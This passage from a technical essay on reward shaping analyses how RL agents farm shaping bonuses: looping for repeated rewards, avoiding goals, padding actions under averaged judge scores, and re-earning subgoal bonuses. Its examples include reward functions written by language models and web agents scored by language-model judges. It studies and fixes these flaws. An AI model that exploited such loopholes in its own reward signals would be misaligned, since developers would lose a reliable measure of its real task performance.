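The agent earns 0.2 for the first climb from 0.3 to 0.5 and nothing for later climbs between the same levels. Over the whole episode, it can earn at most 1 minus its starting progress. As with the milestones, the state has to include m, because otherwise the same change in state would earn 0.2 the first time and 0 afterwards.

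Unlike a potential-based reward, this one never penalises a step backwards, whether or not the step is necessary. A robot that reaches 0.9 and drops the part keeps all the reward it has received, and it gets no further guidance until it passes 0.9 again. A single false reading of 0.95 would use up nearly all of the reward.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested a related idea on Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to reach a hilltop. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They compared three ways to encourage the car to climb:

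- A reward for its current distance from the bottom took the car further early on. Later, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting this reward.
- A potential-based reward with the same distance as the potential did no harm but didn't help. The car lost reward every time it rolled back, and it has to roll back to build up speed.
- A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner, and the agent did not exploit it.

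In the third version, the record covers all of training instead of a single episode. It is smoothed because the car sometimes gets further by luck before it can do so reliably.

### Potentials over what the agent knows

The greatest distance so far depends on the car's past states as well as its current one, so the original theorem doesn't cover it. Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials φ(h) that depend on the agent's entire history h of states, actions and rewards. A history determines what the agent could know about its environment, so these potentials can measure the agent's knowledge as well as its position. The shaping reward is γφ(h') − φ(h), where h' is the history one step later.

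The first of two proven results concerns the search for a learning algorithm that does well on average over a family of tasks while it is still learning. Shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged if and only if they have this potential-based form.

In one test, each task had two levers that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the learner had ten pulls. The learner received a bonus for pulling the first lever that had paid out. Giving this bonus as a potential sped up the search and did no lasting harm, but giving it as a direct reward produced learners that stuck with that lever even when it was the worse one.

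The second result covers ordinary training of a single agent. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls, it eventually has almost no room left to rise, so how much it can mislead the agent shrinks toward zero.

For example, in the experiment, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers tried so far. This potential led agents to try more levers, and they still ended up pulling the right one every time. But a bonus for varied behaviour made agents keep switching between the right lever and useless ones.

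This gives designers a way to repair curiosity bonuses. A common kind rewards an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. The agent can collect this reward forever by standing in front of a television that shows random channels, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. Lidayan and colleagues split the bonus into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model in the current state, so the agent loses the reward it gained for entering a state when it leaves. The other is the best accuracy that the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching television can't raise indefinitely.

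Potential-based rewards can encourage an agent to end an episode early. Once the potential has settled at a value c, the formula gives −(1 − γ)c on every step, and the agent can escape this penalty by ending the episode. In Mountain Car, the agent does this by reaching the goal, so the penalty does no harm. If a robot's episode ended when it fell over, the same penalty would favour falling. Resetting the final potential to zero would remove the problem, but Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the rewards in this way, because information doesn't lose all its value when an episode ends.

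### Step costs

A penalty on every step requires no record of the past. In the ring of four states, an extra penalty of 1.25 per step was enough to stop the loop from yielding a net reward. But Mountain Car already had a penalty of 1 per step, and the agent still farmed the reward for distance.

A penalty of 1.25 per step adds up to 125 over a 100-step route. This exceeds the ring's prize of 100, so an agent that could crash would do better to crash at once. Setting the penalty also requires estimating the best loop's average reward per step, which is hard to do for a learned reward function.

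### Safeguards in rewards that language models write

Language models now write many reward functions, usually as short programs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them for grid tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One of its programs gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time.

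The researchers' safeguards mostly consist of giving each bonus only once. In their detailed prompt, they ask for "one-time milestones recorded in state" and for bonuses that stay smaller than the reward for success. In another prompt, they forbid bonuses for every step. The generated program's memory lasts for one episode. The agent sees only the part of the grid in front of it, so it has to infer from the scene which bonuses are left.

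In one case, the first draft of the reward function gave 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, and 29% of attempts succeeded in a short training run. The next draft replaced this with a bonus for getting further to the right than ever before, and success rose to 67%. The final version dropped that bonus too and penalised standing still. After full training, its success rate was 99%.

Written warnings seem to help. On a harder task with a corridor, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when Haiku revised its programs using only the training results, and 70.7% when the prompt also described common mistakes. Those mistakes included misused actions and bonuses that are too small as well as repeated rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much the warning about repeated rewards helped on its own.

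An automatic alarm that goes off when reward is high but success is low was less reliable. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the alarm raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%, apparently because the alarm had triggered unnecessary changes.

### Safeguards in rewards that language models score

*3SPO* (2026) combines several defences for agents that operate software. An agent earns a bonus for reaching a screen it hasn't seen in the current run. It also earns reward equal to the drop in a difficulty score from one screen to the next, and loses reward if the score rises. As a screen becomes familiar, the weight on the bonus shrinks and the weight on the score difference grows.

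Because this weight depends on the screen the agent is leaving, gains and losses don't quite cancel. A move from a familiar screen to an easier, unfamiliar one earns up to half the difference, while the move back brings almost no penalty. The agent is again rewarded for gains without being penalised for losses, although this effect fades as it visits the second screen more often.

Other designs use a language model to judge repetition. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an evaluator reads a web agent's finished run and scores each action from −3 to 3. It is instructed to give 0 to an action whose effect is immediately undone. This rule catches a step forward followed by a step back, but it could miss a longer loop.

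*VAGEN* (2025) describes agents that kept reusing sentences that had once earned a high reward, even where they no longer fitted. It applies a penalty of 0.1 to reasoning that is both repeated and wrong, so an agent can still repeat correct reasoning without penalty.

The judge in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) compares each research action with everything the agent has already explored. It scores novelty and usefulness from −1 to 1, and the reward is the average over all actions. Averaging usually discourages padding, but here every unused action counts as −1. If an agent may take ten actions and has taken four that each scored 0.5, stopping gives an average of −0.4, while adding an action that scores −0.5 raises the average to −0.35. The agent therefore gains from using its whole allowance, as long as each extra action scores above −1.

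A stricter option is to withhold every extra reward until the task is done. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trains a medical search agent with rewards for correct answers and for correct formatting. When the agent could earn the formatting reward with a wrong answer, its formatting improved steadily while its accuracy showed no clear gain. Both improved when it could earn that reward only with a correct answer. However, a reward withheld in this way can't guide an agent that has not yet succeeded.

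### When the subgoal changes

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the potential-based theorem to a language model's scores directly. One language model divides a task into subgoals, and a score from 0 to 1 estimates how close the agent is to the current subgoal g. They use this score as the potential and give the agent

γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

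They state that this can't change the optimal policy, however wrong the scores are. That holds only while the subgoal stays the same. When the agent picks up a key, for example, the score for "pick up the key" rises to 1, but the same state scores only 0.1 for the next subgoal, "open the door". On its next step the agent loses 0.1 instead of 1, so it keeps a reward of about 0.9 for completing the first subgoal.

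Such a bonus can mislead the agent if the plan is poor. In a test on 20 grid tasks, the planner's lists averaged eight subgoals, of which about five matched nothing in a correct plan. The agent may also be able to profit from a loop, because the planner revises its list at regular intervals. It could drop the key, wait for "pick up the key" to return to the list, and earn the bonus again.

The correct formula, γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g), evaluates the new state s' under the new subgoal g'. This is another form of Devlin and Kudenko's rule, because the amount the agent loses on leaving a state must match the amount it gained on arriving.

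The experiments of Hounwanou and colleagues could not have revealed the problem. Their numerical check used a three-state task with no changes of subgoal. They switched the shaping reward off in the training runs because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agents in those runs never moved past their first subgoal anyway, because the planner's wording didn't match the phrases the program recognized as complete.
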